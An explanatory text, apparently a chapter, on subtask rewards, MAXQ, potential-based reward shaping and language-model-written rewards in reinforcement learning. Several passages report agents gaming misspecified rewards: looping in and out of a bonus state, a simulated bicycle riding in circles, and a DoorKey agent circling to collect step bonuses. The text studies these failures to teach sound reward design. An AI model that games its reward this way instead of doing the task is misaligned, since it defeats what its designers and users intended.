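The most thorough treatment of subtask rewards is the MAXQ method. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) illustrates it with a taxi on a grid of 25 squares, four of which are marked red, green, blue and yellow. A passenger waits on one of the marked squares and has one of them as the destination. The taxi can move in four directions, pick up and put down. The reward is −1 for every action, 20 for a delivery, and −10 for trying to pick up or put down at the wrong time or place. Rewards are not discounted.

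The designer draws a *task graph* that determines which subtasks can call which others:

- Root, the whole task, can call Get and Put.
- Get can call Navigate and the pick-up action.
- Put can call Navigate and the put-down action.
- Navigate, which takes the taxi to a given marked square, can call the four moves.

For each subtask, the designer also specifies the states in which it ends and a subtask reward for each way of ending. The agent learns the policies. Because Get and Put both use Navigate, the agent has to learn only once how to drive to the red square.

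### Reward during a subtask and after it

MAXQ splits the value of a choice into two parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

Here i is the current subtask, and a is either a primitive action or another subtask. V(a, s) is the reward the agent expects while doing a, starting from state s. C(i, s, a) is the reward it expects between the end of a and the end of i. If a is itself a subtask, V(a, s) splits in the same way.

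For example, suppose the taxi is one square south of a passenger on red who is going to blue, which is 7 moves from red. The trip takes 10 actions and earns 20, so its value is 10. MAXQ builds this up from four numbers:

- −1 for the move north;
- 0 for the rest of Navigate, which ends with that move;
- −1 for the rest of Get, which is the pick-up;
- 12 for the rest of Root, which is 20 for the delivery minus 8 more actions.

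Dietterich proves that numbers of this kind can represent the value of any policy the task graph allows. They all measure the task's own reward. The subtask rewards enter only during learning, when the agent keeps a second set of C values that includes them. It uses the second set to choose actions inside a subtask and the first set to calculate the subtask's value to its parent. If it kept only one set, the subtask rewards would "contaminate" the values throughout the hierarchy, and the agent would in effect be solving a task with a different reward function.

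This bookkeeping gives the parent an accurate estimate of the reward collected during a subtask, but the agent can still learn a way to do the subtask that loses a lot of reward. Inside a subtask, the agent maximises the task's reward until the subtask ends, plus the subtask reward, which depends on how it ends. In his experiments, Dietterich usually set the subtask reward to 0 for ending in a goal state and to a large fixed penalty, such as −100, for ending anywhere else.

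Dietterich found it easy to make mistakes in defining the goal states of subtasks. When he rebuilt Parr and Russell's maze program in MAXQ, one subtask had to take the agent along a hallway to an intersection. He had to require a different intersection from the one the agent had just left. Otherwise the agent would have learned to step back into that one, because it was nearest. Parr and Russell didn't need this condition because their agent learns every choice from the reward for the whole task, and stepping back brings it no closer to the goal.

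### The fickle passenger

While driving to red, the taxi can ignore where the passenger wants to go. Dietterich calls this *state abstraction*, and it greatly reduces what the agent has to learn. In his lecture slides *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, he counts the values each method has to store for the taxi task. Ordinary Q-learning needs 3,000. MAXQ needs 14,000 if every subtask takes the whole state into account, but only 632 if each subtask ignores what doesn't matter to it.

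Dietterich tested the method on a harder version of the task. Each move had a 20% chance of going off to one side. Once the taxi had left the pick-up square, there was a 30% chance that the passenger would change destination. A taxi that runs every subtask to its end then drives to the old destination before responding, so the best policy lies outside the hierarchy. The 1999 preprint reports these results, averaged over 100 runs:

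| Agent | Speed of learning | Final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | About 80,000 steps to match the best hierarchical policy | Optimal |
| MAXQ, whole state | Better than Q-learning at first, then slower | Took longer to converge than Q-learning |
| MAXQ, state abstraction | About 40,000 steps to match the best hierarchical policy | Best the hierarchy allows |
| MAXQ, state abstraction, reconsidering at every step | Faster than without reconsidering | Optimal |

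The last agent began by running each subtask to its end. Over the first 50 trials, it gradually committed to each subtask for less time, until it was choosing a subtask at every step. This is the same remedy as interrupting an option.

In this task, the hierarchy helped only when combined with state abstraction. The same was true in a second maze, where MAXQ with abstraction learned about three times as fast as Q-learning, and MAXQ without it learned much more slowly. Parr and Russell's maze is a partial exception. Almost none of the state can be left out of a subtask there, and MAXQ had to store 52,043 values while Q-learning needed fewer than 16,704. MAXQ still learned about ten times as fast as Q-learning, but the two agents explored differently, which makes their speeds harder to compare.

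### A room with two doors

The goal in MAXQ is recursive optimality, where the agent optimises each subtask for its own reward and takes the policies of the subtasks below it as given. Dietterich uses a room with two doors to show that this can fall short of hierarchical optimality, the best performance the hierarchy allows.

Suppose every step gives a reward of -1 and there is no discounting. Door A is 3 steps from the agent and 9 steps from the goal. Door B is 4 steps from the agent and 5 steps from the goal. The designer divides the task into "leave the room" and "go to the goal", and sets the subtask reward for leaving through either door to 0.

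| | Door A | Door B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward before leaving the room | −3 | −4 |
| Reward after leaving the room | −9 | −5 |
| Reward for the whole task | −12 | −9 |
| Score in the subtask with exit rewards of 0 and 0 | −3 | −4 |
| Score in the subtask with exit rewards of −9 and −5 | −12 | −9 |

With exit rewards of 0, the agent leaves by door A and reaches the goal in 12 steps, although the route through door B takes only 9. It has solved both subtasks perfectly, since there is no quicker way out of the room and no quicker way from door A to the goal, so more training won't help. The hierarchy isn't too restrictive either, because it allows the route through door B.

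By the test of perfect learning, the exit rewards aren't part of the global objective, because J still ranks the route through B first. Unlike hints, though, they keep their influence as the learner improves. The agent takes the worse route because it has learned to maximize the subtask reward.

Exit rewards of −9 and −5 fix the problem by making the subtask's score equal to the reward for the whole task. Only the difference of 4 between them affects which exit the agent chooses, but that difference has to be right. If it were 2, the agent would correctly choose B from its starting square. From one step closer to A, however, it would choose A and take 11 more steps to finish the whole task, when going back to B would take 10.

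These exit rewards are the values of the two doors for the rest of the task, which the designer didn't know. A designer who knew them would already have solved that part of the task. Dietterich therefore describes choosing exit rewards as guessing the optimal value of every state in which a subtask can end.

### Learning the exit rewards, or avoiding them

The agent can try to learn the exit rewards. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses, solves all the subtasks, works out from the solution what each exit is worth, and repeats the process with the new figures. In the two-door room, the first round would send the agent through A. Once the agent had computed that the doors were worth −9 and −5, the next round would send it through B. Dean and Lin proved that the method converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but solving the subtasks repeatedly can take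 as long as solving the original task without a hierarchy. In his slides, Dietterich suggests adjusting the exit reward a little each time a subtask ends:

new exit reward = (1 − β) × old exit reward + β × the parent's estimate of the value of that exit

Here β is a small learning rate. He expected this to reach a hierarchically optimal policy too, but had not proved it.

The designer can also avoid the guess by splitting the subtask into "leave by door A" and "leave by door B". Each has only one acceptable exit, so the parent task chooses between the doors. It compares −3 − 9 with −4 − 5 and picks B. Dietterich points out that earlier researchers hadn't noticed the problem because their subtasks all had a single end state. Splitting works well for two doors but would be unwieldy for a subtask that can end in hundreds of states.

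Exit rewards of 0 do have the advantage of staying the same when the goal moves. The agent can learn once how to leave the room and use that skill in every task. To choose the right door each time, it would have to include the goal's location in the state it considers while still in the room. Dietterich concludes that state abstraction and hierarchical optimality are in general incompatible. He prefers abstraction because it speeds up learning so much, and suggests relaxing it later where the policy needs to improve.

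A related difficulty arises if the taxi has a fuel tank and there is a penalty of 20 for running out. The best way to drive to a given square doesn't depend on the fuel level, so Navigate should be able to ignore it. But the taxi can run out during Navigate, and an agent that ignores the fuel level can't predict the penalty. In Dietterich's solution, the designer uses knowledge of the stages to divide up the task's reward, assigning the penalties for moves to Navigate and the fuel penalty to Root. The parts still add up to the original reward, so J doesn't change.

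*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposed rewarding sub-agents in this way as a means of supervision. A top-level agent could learn from very sparse rewards and delegate its actions to sub-agents, giving them a synthetic reward for completing the actions correctly. The sub-agents could delegate in the same way. They would get frequent feedback even if the top-level agent got very little. The paper warned in a footnote that the sub-agents might act in ways that don't serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as people may worry that the top-level agent doesn't serve theirs. The agent that leaves by door A is a mild example of this mismatch.

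### Keeping the task's reward inside the subtask

Many subtask rewards ignore the task's reward entirely, for example by charging 1 per step until the agent reaches a doorway. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead keep the task's reward while the option runs. When it stops, they add the agent's own estimate of what the final state is worth, plus a bonus. The agent looks for the policy and stopping rule that maximise

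E[ R₁ + γ R₂ + … + γᴷ⁻¹ R_K + γᴷ⁻¹ z(S_K) ]

where K is the step at which the option stops, S_K is the state it stops in, and z is the stopping value:

z(s) = v̂(s) + (w̄ − w) x(s)

Here v̂(s) is the agent's current estimate of the value of state s for the main task, which it computes as a weighted sum of state features. The option should attain one of these features, x, such as being in a hallway. The feature's current weight is w, and w̄ is a higher weight that it might have at some other time. The term (w̄ − w) x(s) is the *stopping bonus*. Without it, the subtask would be roughly the same as the main task, and solving it would probably add nothing new.

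In the two-door room, a bonus for being outside the room would be the same at both doors. Once the agent had good estimates for the doors, their stopping values would differ by the required 4, and it would choose B without any guess from the designer. The drawback, which Dietterich identified, is that the option now depends on where the goal is, so the agent has to relearn it when the goal moves.

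Sutton and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of two rooms joined by a hallway. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step in a field between the start and the hallway, so the best route goes around the field. They gave a planner accurate models of the primitive actions and, in some runs, of one option for reaching the hallway. The planner eventually found the best policy in every case. Compared with using primitive actions alone, it was much faster with a reward-respecting option, which avoids the field, and slower with a shortest-path option, which cuts through it.

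The size of the bonus affected both the option's path and the speed of planning. With w̄ at 1, the option went around the field. At 100, the bonus outweighed the penalties, and the option again took the shortest path through the field. At 10, its behaviour was in between, though planning was still fast. At 0.1, planning was fastest at first but fell behind later. The bonus specifies how much task reward the agent should give up to reach the hallway, which is close to the information that Li and Czarnecki find missing from hierarchical frameworks. But the bonus applies only inside the subtask. The planner evaluates the finished option by the task's reward and can still use primitive actions, so the hallway remains a hint whatever the size of the bonus.

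In a larger test, Sutton and colleagues used four rooms with unreliable moves and compared four ways of producing options. Planning was fastest with reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options and then by eigenoptions, which come from the layout of the grid and ignore the task's reward. Planning was slowest with options from option-critic, which learns them directly from the task's reward without defining subtasks. Many of these options looked like random behaviour over much of the grid. Sutton and colleagues attribute this partly to option-critic learning only about states it often visits, and partly to the lack of a separate stopping value to make the options distinct. Using the task's reward was therefore not enough to produce useful options. Planning with primitive actions alone started slowly but finished slightly ahead of every set of options, though they say this difference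 may not be significant.

### Subtask rewards from language models

In most of this work, a person chooses the subgoals and decides how to reward them. Earlier neural-network methods used simple signals for the reward, such as a point for reaching the subgoal or a score for getting closer to it. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2026), in *Skill-Latent Rewards*, hand much of the work to language models. Their method has four steps:

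1. A language model proposes several lists of subgoals. The researchers train an agent with each list and keep the one with the highest average return.
2. The language model writes several reward formulas that depend on the current subgoal. After the researchers have checked that these work in the environment, the model picks the best.
3. During training, a second model that handles both images and text looks at the scene and identifies the current subgoal.
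4. A neural network combines the formula's assessments into a running prediction of the total return. The agent's reward for each step is the change in this prediction.

One test task is DoorKey, where the agent has to fetch a key, open a locked door and reach a goal. A list of three subgoals (pick up the key, open the door, reach the goal) worked better than a more detailed list of five that also included walking to the key and walking to the door.

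Over four training runs on DoorKey, the method learned faster than training on the task's reward alone and faster than three other ways of redistributing reward. One of these used the same kind of language-model assessment but judged every step against the whole task instead of the current subgoal. It learned more slowly and less consistently, which suggests that the subgoals helped. On a longer task with two locked doors, only the new method and plain training on the task's reward succeeded in all three runs. The other methods mostly failed because their prediction networks became numerically unstable, so this result is weaker evidence that the subgoals helped.

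Training on the task's reward was the slowest method on DoorKey, but it eventually caught up and in some cases finished about 5% higher. With so few runs, that difference could be chance. It could also come from training the other agents on the redistributed reward, which is not guaranteed to have the same best policy as the task's own.

The method also still relies on human knowledge. To teach the image model to recognise subgoals, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison wrote rules that check the simulator's internal state, such as whether the agent is carrying the key. A robot outside a simulator would have no such record to learn from.

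*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a language model may propose subgoals that sound plausible but are physically impossible, and recommends checking each one against hard constraints before the agent acts on it. It also recommends testing each low-level skill separately, because in any hierarchy, if the lower level can't reliably reach a subgoal, the higher level may learn odd behaviour to compensate, which hides the problem. Such a test would catch a taxi that can't find its way to red, but it would miss the agent that leaves by door A, because that agent would get a perfect score.

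## Subgoal bonuses and reward shaping

Designers often add a bonus to the task's reward, R, for reaching a subgoal, which is simpler than giving the subtask its own reward. Adding rewards to guide learning is usually called *reward shaping*. Whether the subgoal also becomes part of the objective depends on the form of the added reward, F.

### A bonus for every visit

Take the maze again, where the landmark ψ is 4 steps from the start and 6 from the goal, and the direct route takes 6 steps. With γ still at 0.9 and a reward of 1 for the goal, suppose the designer adds 0.5 for every step that enters ψ. An agent next to ψ can step in, step out and step in again, earning 0.5 on every second step. Doing this for ever is worth

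0.5 + 0.81 × 0.5 + 0.81² × 0.5 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.63

From the same square, going through ψ to the goal is worth only 0.5 + 0.9⁶ ≈ 1.03. The table gives the values from the start of the maze, and its last column covers a bonus the agent can earn only once.

| Policy | Task's reward only | With 0.5 for every visit | With 0.5 for the first visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
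| Through ψ to the goal | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| To ψ, then in and out for ever | 0 | 1.92 | 0.36 |

When the agent earns a bonus for every visit to the subgoal, the policy that never reaches the goal has the highest return. More training won't help, because a perfect learner would choose this policy too.

Randløv and Alstrøm ran into the same problem in 1998, when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the case to a short row of squares. Each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, a move forward gives 2 and a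 move back still gives −1. Each forward-and-back pair then gives a total of 1, so an agent that repeats it for long enough collects more than the reward for reaching the goal.

### A bonus for the first visit

An obvious fix is to give the bonus only once, which requires the state to record whether the agent has already visited ψ. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish one-time bonuses from bonuses that an agent can receive at every step in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. Repeated bonuses can give the agent an incentive to prolong an episode or avoid finishing it. A one-time bonus can't accumulate like this, but it can still change which trajectories the agent prefers.

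The last column of the table shows such a change. Going in and out of ψ is no longer attractive, but the route through ψ now beats the direct route, 0.75 to 0.59. The designer meant the landmark as a hint, but the bonus makes the agent take 10 steps instead of 6. A smaller bonus would avoid this. In this maze, the best policy stays the same if a one-time bonus is below about 0.28 or a per-visit bonus is below about 0.15. But to calculate these limits, the designer has to know the route lengths, which the agent was supposed to find out.

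For a taxi that earns its reward just for arriving, the same change is an improvement. A one-time bonus of 0.5 for picking up the passenger makes the detour worthwhile. But the bonus doesn't guarantee the pick-up. If the pick-up point were 7 steps from the start instead of 4, and still 6 from the destination, collecting the passenger would be worth 0.55 and driving straight to the destination 0.59, so the taxi would skip the passenger. A larger bonus would make longer detours worthwhile, but the taxi would still skip a passenger who was far enough away.

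### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present, found a form of F that leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. The added reward is the discounted change in potential:

F(s, a, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose ψ has a potential of 0.5 and every other state has a potential of 0. Entering ψ now adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the reward. Leaving it subtracts 0.5 one step later, which discounts to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 at the time of entering, so the agent gains nothing by going in and out of ψ, however often it does so. In Klassen's row of squares, where γ is 1, the designer can make the potential rise by 3 from each square to the next. A move forward then gives a reward of 2 and a move back gives −4, so the pair totals −2,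 as it did before shaping.

The same cancellation happens along any trajectory. Each state that the agent passes through adds its potential when the agent enters and subtracts it when the agent leaves, with the same discount both times. Over N steps, only the potentials of the last and first states remain:

Σₜ γᵗ [ γ Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) ] = γᴺ Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the task goes on for ever, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term γᴺ Φ(s_N) shrinks to 0. The expected return under R + F is then

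J_shaped(π) = J(π) − E[ Φ(s₀) ]

The policy does not affect the starting state, so adding F subtracts the same number from every policy's score. This preserves the ranking of all policies, not just which ones are best. R and R + F therefore specify the same objective under the definition Subramani and colleagues use. An agent that comes close to the best score under R + F comes equally close under R.

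Klassen gives a second proof, which explains what happens to the individual decisions. Let Q*(s, a) be the best expected return after taking action a in state s. It satisfies

Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′) ]

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman optimality equation, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the expectation, gives the same equation with R + F in place of R and Q* − Φ in place of Q*. The optimal action values for the shaped task are therefore Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). In any given state, shaping changes the value of every action by the same amount, so the best action stays the same.

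*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, without further assumptions about the environment, the only other safe change is multiplying the reward by a positive constant. If F doesn't have the potential-based form, there are transition probabilities and task rewards for which training on R + F leads to a policy that is suboptimal under R. Some other bonuses are still harmless in particular tasks. A one-time bonus of 0.1 is harmless in the maze, for example, because the detour is too long for it to matter. But a designer who doesn't know the environment well enough to check a particular bonus can rely only on potentials. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem to describe all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

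### Where episodes end

The proof assumes that the number of steps grows without limit, but most training uses episodes that end. The term γᴺ Φ(s_N) then doesn't vanish, and it depends on the agent's final state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9 and a starting potential of 0, the agent receives 900 for entering the first state and 109 for entering the second. It prefers the first state, which has the lower original reward, whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

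Grześ earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step of an episode. This only moves the problem back by one step, because the states just before the end can differ in potential in the same way. The solution is to set the potential to 0 in the state where the episode ends, so that the agent loses all its built-up credit on the last step. The rule also covers episodes that stop because of a time limit. If time runs out in the middle of the maze, the potential of the agent's square must count as 0 this time, although it can have its usual value in other episodes.

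The potential may also change during learning, for example because the designer learns it from data. Grześ notes that this is safe under fairly mild conditions. The sum shows that the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state must match the amount added when it entered. If the state's potential drops in between, the agent keeps the difference as extra reward.

### Choosing a potential

Potentials can't change the ranking, but they can greatly affect how fast the agent finds the best policy. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state. With this potential in the maze, every step along a shortest path to the goal, including the last, has a shaped reward of 0, and each step away from the goal has a negative shaped reward equal to 19% of the current square's value. The agent can then choose correctly by looking only one step ahead.

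The designer has to guess these values, as with Dietterich's exit rewards, but a wrong potential only delays learning, whereas a wrong exit reward can make the agent leave by the worse door no matter how long it trains.

Ng and colleagues tested rough guesses as potentials. In Klassen's account of the experiments, the agent starts in one corner of a square grid and has to reach the opposite corner. It receives a reward of −1 per step, without discounting, and each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. An agent heading for the goal therefore gets about 0.8 squares closer per step, so Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as a potential. They also tried half that amount.

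A second experiment built the potential from subgoals. The agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the state recorded how many it had. With n flags collected, the potential was

Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where t is an estimate of the number of steps for the whole trip. The formula divides the trip into five equal stages and assumes that the agent is on average halfway through the current one. If t is 50, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag. The agent learned faster with this potential than without shaping, and Ng and colleagues also tried a more finely tuned version. A designer can construct a similar potential from a reward machine, a finite-state machine that tracks the stage of a task.

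The flags were necessary because the task didn't count as finished without them, not because of the bonus of 10 per flag. The potential only gave the agent feedback on its progress before it had ever completed the trip.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compares potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping rewards on a humanoid robot and finds that potential-based shaping speeds up learning only marginally but is much less sensitive to the scale of the shaping terms. The theorem gives a reason to expect the lower sensitivity, since scaling a potential produces another potential and leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas scaling up an ordinary bonus can make it large enough to change the best policy.

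### Shaping as a starting guess

Many learning methods estimate each action's value, starting from some number, often 0. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing these starting numbers.

Suppose two agents learn by Q-learning. One starts with all its estimates at 0 and receives shaping rewards. The other receives no shaping rewards, but its estimate for each action in state s starts at Φ(s). As before, ψ has a potential of 0.5 and every other state has a potential of 0. When the agents first enter ψ, the shaped agent receives 0.45 and its estimates for ψ are 0, so it raises its estimate for the action it just took from 0 towards 0.45. The other agent receives nothing, but its estimates for ψ are 0.5, or 0.45 when discounted by one step, so it makes the same update. When they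 leave ψ, the shaped agent receives −0.5 and lowers its estimate from 0 towards −0.5, and the other agent makes an equal change by lowering its estimate from 0.5 towards 0.

As long as the two agents have the same experience, their estimates for a state differ by exactly Φ(s). Agents normally choose an action by comparing the estimates for the actions in that state, and a constant difference doesn't affect the comparison. The two agents therefore behave alike throughout training, unless the method compares estimates in some unusual way.

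The equivalence shows that the designer's potential serves as the agent's initial estimate of how good each state is, which experience then corrects. Adding a constant to the potential doesn't change the ranking, but it can affect exploration, because high initial values make an agent optimistic. Grześ mentions a related result, that shaping preserves the optimism of agents that rely on it to explore if the potential of every state is at least as high as its true optimal value.

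### Why a potential can't require the pick-up

In the earlier taxi example, the reward counts only arrival. The designer now gives every state with a passenger aboard a potential of 0.5, and every other state a potential of 0. Picking up the passenger adds 0.45 to the reward. Each later step with the passenger aboard subtracts 0.05, because 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05. The step that ends the trip subtracts the full 0.5, since the potential must be 0 there. Discounted to the start, these bonuses and penalties add up to exactly 0. The route through the pick-up point is still worth 0.39 and the direct route 0.59, so a perfect learner takes the direct route without picking up the passenger.

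Raising the potential to 500 would not help, because every bonus and penalty would grow in proportion. The theorem guarantees that shaping can't add a requirement, whether mistaken or correct. By the test of perfect learning, a subgoal in a potential is therefore always a hint. If the pick-up is a requirement, the designer has to put it into R, for instance by rewarding delivery instead of arrival. The same potential is then useful, because it rewards a pick-up as progress long before the taxi's first successful delivery.

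A designer could be misled by a taxi agent that has not finished learning. With shaping, the agent initially assigns a high value to having a passenger aboard, so it may pick people up early in training. If training stops there, the agent will seem to have learned the pick-up requirement. With more experience, it would learn that the direct route scores higher and stop picking people up.

### Potentials from language models

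A potential tolerates bad guesses, so it is an attractive way to use a language model's judgement. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) propose an agent that uses a language model as its planner. The model turns a written task into a list of subgoals, then scores from 0 to 1 how close the current state is to completing the current subgoal. The potential is this score multiplied by a constant. A separate check determines when to move on to the next subgoal.

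They argue that the potential's scores can be arbitrarily wrong without changing the best policy. They checked this on a three-state problem with four potentials, including one that pointed the wrong way and had values 10 to 20 times as large as the task's rewards. The best policy was the same with all four.

The guarantee has a gap, however, where the subgoal changes. Their formula uses the old subgoal for both terms of the shaping reward:

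F = γ Φ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

On the next step, the agent has a new subgoal, so the shaping reward subtracts a different potential than it added. Suppose the planner in the maze lists "reach the landmark" and then "reach the goal", and completing a subgoal has a potential of 0.5. Entering ψ adds 0.45 for completing the first subgoal. When the agent leaves, its potential for the second subgoal is still 0, so nothing is subtracted. The 0.45 therefore works like a one-time bonus, and the route through ψ is now worth 0.39 + 0.33 ≈ 0.72, more than the direct route.

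The formula would be safe if its first term used the new subgoal whenever the subgoal changes. The potential should then also count completed subgoals, as it did for the flags, or it would drop back to 0 each time the agent made progress. A nonzero potential in the final state could also do harm in a task with several possible endings. Grześ's condition would set it to 0. In the three-state problem, where it did no harm, Hounwanou and colleagues report a shaped value of 0.71 with a constant potential of 1. This equals 0.9 − 1 + 0.81, where 0.81 is the discounted potential of the final state.

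There is also no evidence yet that the scores speed up learning. Hounwanou and colleagues trained agents on a version of the DoorKey task, but they switched shaping off because calling the language model twice per step would have taken weeks on their computer. With the planner alone, the agent succeeded in 9.3% of episodes, compared with 28.1% for ordinary PPO. They did only three short runs of each, and the results overlapped widely. The planner's instructions, such as "Turn left to face east again", never matched the phrases used in the completion check, so the agent remained on its first subgoal in every episode.

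### Milestone rewards for web agents

Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, gave up the strict guarantee and obtained a large practical gain. Their method, MiRA, trains a language model to carry out tasks on websites, such as finding the first item on a to-do list and opening it. The task's own reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. MiRA adds *milestone rewards*, which the agent earns as it makes progress through a list of subgoals:

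1. A larger language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes the subgoals for each task.
2. It also checks at each step of a recorded attempt which subgoals the agent has completed.
3. The method converts successful attempts into a smooth measure of progress from 0 to 1. If an attempt has three subgoals and completes the first two at steps 2 and 4, step 3 gets a progress of 0.5.
4. A second network, the potential critic, learns to predict this progress from the current page and the agent's past actions.
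5. During training, the agent receives the task's reward plus 0.3 times the change in predicted progress.

The researchers tested MiRA on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on five kinds of website, including an online shop, a forum and a map. Their main model was Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4% |
| Imitation of example solutions | 30.9% |
| Imitation, then MiRA without the potential critic | About 35% |
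| Imitation, then full MiRA | 43.0% |

Imitation accounts for most of the improvement. The milestone rewards contribute about 8 points, roughly twice as much as the rest of the reinforcement learning. They seem to help in the middle of long tasks, as one would expect. The agent got stuck repeating itself in about 21% of attempts, down from about 33% after imitation. Wrong answers became more common, partly because more attempts got as far as giving an answer.

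MiRA's extra reward resembles a potential but differs in ways that matter for the guarantee. It adds the change in progress without the factor γ. In the maze, entering ψ would then add 0.5, and leaving it one step later would subtract 0.5, or 0.45 after discounting. Each round trip would gain 0.05, and going in and out forever would give a total of about 0.26. This total is still positive, but it is a tenth of what the plain bonus gave and too little to compete with reaching the goal.

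How the shaped reward treats the end of an episode probably matters more, because a failed attempt keeps the credit for the progress it made. For example, assume there is no discounting. A policy that succeeds 20% of the time and otherwise completes no subgoals has a shaped score of 0.2 × 1.3 = 0.26. A policy that succeeds only 10% of the time but otherwise completes two thirds of its subgoals scores 0.1 × 1.3 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.31. The shaped reward ranks the second policy higher, although it succeeds half as often.

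Wang, Gooding and colleagues say they follow a pragmatic approach rather than the classical conditions. They argue that the milestones still don't change the target, because a separate critic learns only from final success and the progress labels come only from successful attempts. These precautions make it more likely that progress coincides with success, but the reward that updates the policy still includes the milestones. The success rates in the table are the better argument for MiRA, since they count only completed tasks. The small weight of 0.3 also limits how far the milestones can outweigh success.

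Their check of the subgoals shows why it would be wrong to treat them as requirements. When an agent completed every subgoal on the list, it succeeded at the task 79% of the time, but only 60% of successful attempts had completed every subgoal. In the other 40%, the agent found another way to do the task or the checker missed a step. The fraction of completed subgoals still predicted success well, so the subgoals are useful as hints.

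### When language models write the bonuses

A language model can also write the whole shaping function as code. Wang, Tang and colleagues studied how this goes wrong. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions for nine small grid tasks, then trained agents with PPO. These functions did not have to be potential-based.

On a larger version of DoorKey, one function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. As with the landmark, repeating the bonus could earn more than reaching the goal. With the γ of 0.99 used in training, an agent that could always step forward would collect up to 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2, while the task gives at most 1 for reaching the goal. Other functions failed because of simpler errors, such as using the wrong numbers for the agent's actions.

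The researchers then let the language model revise its work in up to three rounds. After a short trial of 500 episodes in each round, a program compared the shaped reward with the success rate. A high reward with little success suggested that the agent was collecting bonuses without doing the task, and the program reported this to the language model. The table gives average success rates over ten runs.

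| Reward | DoorKey, 8 × 8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Task's reward only | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Language model, first attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Language model, after revision | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Written by hand | 100.0% | 29.2% |

Success on DoorKey varied widely across the first attempts. When the researchers trained agents with every combination of five reward functions and five random seeds, the choice of reward function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success. A designer with a bad reward function therefore can't expect to get good results by training again with a different seed.

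Much of the gain from revision came from telling the language model what to avoid. When the model saw only the trial's scores, revision reached 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding a fixed list of common failures raised these figures to 87.6% and 70.7%, even without a diagnosis of the particular function. In a stricter comparison, the researchers put the list and a full description of the environment into the first request, and tested three language models on both tasks. Revision improved the average in five of the six cases, but none of the differences was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

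The diagnosis can also be mistaken. In a test with only three runs per condition, removing the warning about collected bonuses raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, which suggests that the warning had led the language model to discard useful rewards. On a task with four connected rooms, agents did best without shaping, reaching 27.2%, compared with 23.3% with the revised functions and 17.7% with the hand-written bonuses.

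## Penalties for switching and for leaving a prior behaviour

Bonuses and potentials reward an agent for the states it reaches. A designer may instead want the agent to behave in a certain way, such as sticking with one activity for a while or keeping to a familiar way of moving. Two terms add these preferences directly to the objective. One penalises switching between options, and the other penalises departing from a prior policy.

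### Learning options from the task's reward alone

The penalty for switching options began as a fix to option-critic, a method that learns options without subgoals or subtask rewards. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced the method, which requires the designer to specify only the number of options. The agent learns each option's policy and stopping rule by making small changes that increase J, while also learning a higher-level policy for choosing between options.

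To adjust the stopping rule, the agent makes the same comparison as for interrupting an option, whenever it arrives in a state s with option o running:

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

Q(s, o) is the value of continuing with option o in state s, and V(s) is the value of choosing again. When A = Q(s, o) − V(s) is negative, the agent slightly raises the probability of stopping in s rather than dropping the option at once. When A is positive, it lowers that probability.

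Bacon and colleagues tested the method in the four rooms, where they moved the goal after 1,000 episodes. The agent with options recovered faster than two agents that used only primitive actions. Its options tended to stop near the doorways, although it was given no information about them. An agent with eight options also outscored DQN, an earlier agent without options, on three of four Atari games.

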